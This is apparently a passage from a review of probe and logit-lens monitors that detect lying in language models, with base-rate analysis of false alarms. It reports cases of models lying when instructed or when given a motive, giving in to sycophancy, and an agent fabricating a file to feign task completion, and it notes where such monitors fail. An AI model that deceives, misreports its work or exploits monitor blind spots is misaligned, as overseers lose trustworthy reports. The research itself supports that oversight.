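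A harder test used prompts that gave the model a motive to mislead without telling it to lie. In one prompt, the model played a Volkswagen salesman who had to close a sale, and a customer asked about a rigged emissions test. The three groups were now lies, honest answers given despite the motive, and answers to a prompt that told the model to be honest. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained in one setting and tested in each.

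| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on motivated lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 90% | 68% |
| Motivated lies | 76% | 82% |

The 68 percent figure is the most relevant for a monitor, because developers can easily collect instructed lies for training but want to catch uninstructed ones. It is well above chance, so the two kinds of lie share something in the hidden states, but it is far too low for a monitor that acts on single answers. The prompts for the uninstructed lies also state the motive openly, and a lie with a less obvious motive could be harder to detect.

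### Preparing the lie before the first word

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia. In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens between the question and the answer end the user's turn and open the model's. When the researchers applied the logit lens to these tokens, they found false answers such as Sydney and Melbourne in the middle and late layers, before the model had written anything. They call this rehearsal.

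They then switched off parts of the model in 200 examples. Switching off the feed-forward steps at the template tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully. They also traced the order of events by blocking attention. The template tokens used information about the subject ("Australia") at around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie at layers 11 to 12. The result reached the token that produces the first word of the answer at around layer 13. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the most influential heads in the same model are in layers 13 to 15.

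In one experiment, Huan and colleagues used questions that the model got wrong less than 10 percent of the time under ordinary prompts and more than 90 percent of the time when told to lie. They could therefore be fairly sure that it knew the answers. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced the false answers under that instruction to about the ordinary error rate. So a few heads seem necessary for the instructed lie but not for giving the right answer.

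Rehearsal gives a monitor only partial evidence of a lie. Candidate answers also appear at many tokens when the model is telling the truth, although its truthful answers didn't depend on the template tokens in the same way. The lens shows the false word the model is preparing, but it might show the same word at the same place in a model that had learned from bad data that Sydney is Australia's capital. To identify a lie, the monitor would need separate evidence that the model also represents the correct answer, Canberra.

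Huan and colleagues compared lies directly with hallucinations. In a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states, hallucinations were generally closer to true answers than lies were, and the groups became more distinct in deeper layers. But the lies came from prompts that asked for false answers and the hallucinations from ordinary prompts, so the difference in distance may reflect the instruction more than the knowledge stored in the model.

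### When the answer comes after a long chain of reasoning

A single forward pass is a small part of what a reasoning model does. Feng and colleagues followed sycophancy through written reasoning in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a tuned lens for each model, divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal parts, and measured the model's leaning along the way:

leaning = score of the model's own answer − score of the suggested answer

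The leaning is the score of the model's own answer, which is the one it gives without any suggestion, minus the score of the user's suggestion. If those scores are 5 and 3, the leaning is +2. A negative leaning means the model favours the suggestion. This measure suits an honesty monitor better than a comparison with the correct answer, because a model can honestly hold a wrong view.

In some responses, the model first favoured the suggestion and returned to its own answer as it reasoned. In others, it started with its own answer and gradually moved to the suggestion. The researchers sorted responses by the answers with and without reasoning, which partly determined where each group started and ended. Still, a monitor that read the hidden states only before reasoning began would often make the wrong prediction for both groups.

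The written reasoning usually didn't show that a model was correcting itself. When the model returned to its own answer, the reasoning most often didn't mention the suggestion. When the model gave in on a question with a definite answer, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly ended with the suggested one. Another model could catch this inconsistency by reading the text, without access to the hidden states.

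The question also arises for agents, which act over many steps. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Nobody told it to deceive. In some runs it reported the problem, and in others it did things like invent a file to make the task look finished.

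For each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the steps before the agent's behaviour revealed the outcome. Their detector compared this average with those from runs known to be honest or deceptive. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 after the first step to 0.80 after ten. This rise is across the steps of a task, not across the model's layers. The setup is closer to real use than one in which a model is instructed to lie.

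Li and colleagues labelled runs by what the agent did, which they acknowledge doesn't establish intent. An agent that wrongly believed it had finished the job could be labelled deceptive. They report no comparison with a detector that uses only the agent's text, so the signal may partly reflect what the agent had already read and written.

### When lies are rare

Laboratory tests usually contain about as many lies as honest answers, but a deployed model might lie only rarely. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a monitor flags 90 percent of lies and 5 percent of other answers. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 90 of the 100 lies and 4,995 of the 99,900 other answers. Only 1.8 percent of the 5,085 flagged answers would be lies.

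The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent for half the alarms to be real. Honest mistakes can make the problem worse. If 10,000 of the 100,000 answers are hallucinations and the monitor also flags 90 percent of those, only 0.7 percent of its alarms are lies.

The detector that Li and colleagues built for agents flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs (86 percent) and 48 of 250 honest ones (19 percent). In their test, 82 percent of the flagged runs were deceptive, but that figure depends on half of all the runs being deceptive. If only one run in 1,000 were deceptive and the detector flagged runs at the same rates, about 0.4 percent of the flagged runs would be deceptive.

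False alarms matter even more if the system acts on them automatically, because a correction that helps on a balanced test can do harm when deception is rare. Li and colleagues tried to correct the flagged runs by adding a vector to the hidden states that pointed towards honest behaviour. This made 121 of the 216 deceptive runs honest, but made 13 of the 48 honest runs deceptive. At the same rates, with 100 deceptive runs among 100,000, the correction would fix about 48 and create about 5,200 new deceptive runs. The real numbers would probably differ, since most ordinary tasks don't involve broken tools or missing files.

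Longer answers have more chances of a false alarm. If a monitor checks each of 20 sentences separately, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and independent errors, an entirely honest answer has a 64 percent chance of at least one alarm. Averaging over the whole answer avoids this but can hide a lie confined to one sentence.

A monitor with many false alarms could still help people choose what to check. In the first example, reviewing the flagged answers, about 5 percent of the total, would find 90 percent of the lies. If a second monitor with the same error rates then checked those answers, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 24 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. Two probes on the same hidden states would probably share many errors, so the second check should use different evidence, such as an agent's log of which tools worked.

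### Access, model size and training

A monitor of this kind needs access to the hidden states, so an outside auditor of a closed model would need the company's cooperation.

Most of the evidence comes from small open models. The models decoded in the studies of rotation, rehearsal and written reasoning had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the agent in the study by Li and colleagues had 14 billion. Pandey tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the mid-layer peak was already absent in the 70-billion-parameter model. Lenses can also be applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that doesn't show that a lie detector developed on small models would work on it.

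Some signals may persist after further training. Pandey trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to stop agreeing with wrong opinions, which cut its sycophancy from 28 to 2 percent. The probe's AUROC on false statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836. But training can make internal monitors unreliable, so developers should retest them whenever they retrain the model.

A monitor that reads the layers should also outperform the simpler check of asking the same question again in a neutral setting and comparing the answers. This check requires only one more short answer and no access to the hidden states. It works for sycophancy, where removing the user's opinion often brings back the model's own answer. It fails if the model gives the same false answer both times, because the model could be either misinformed or lying consistently. Tests of honesty monitors should include these cases, since hidden states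 would be most useful there.
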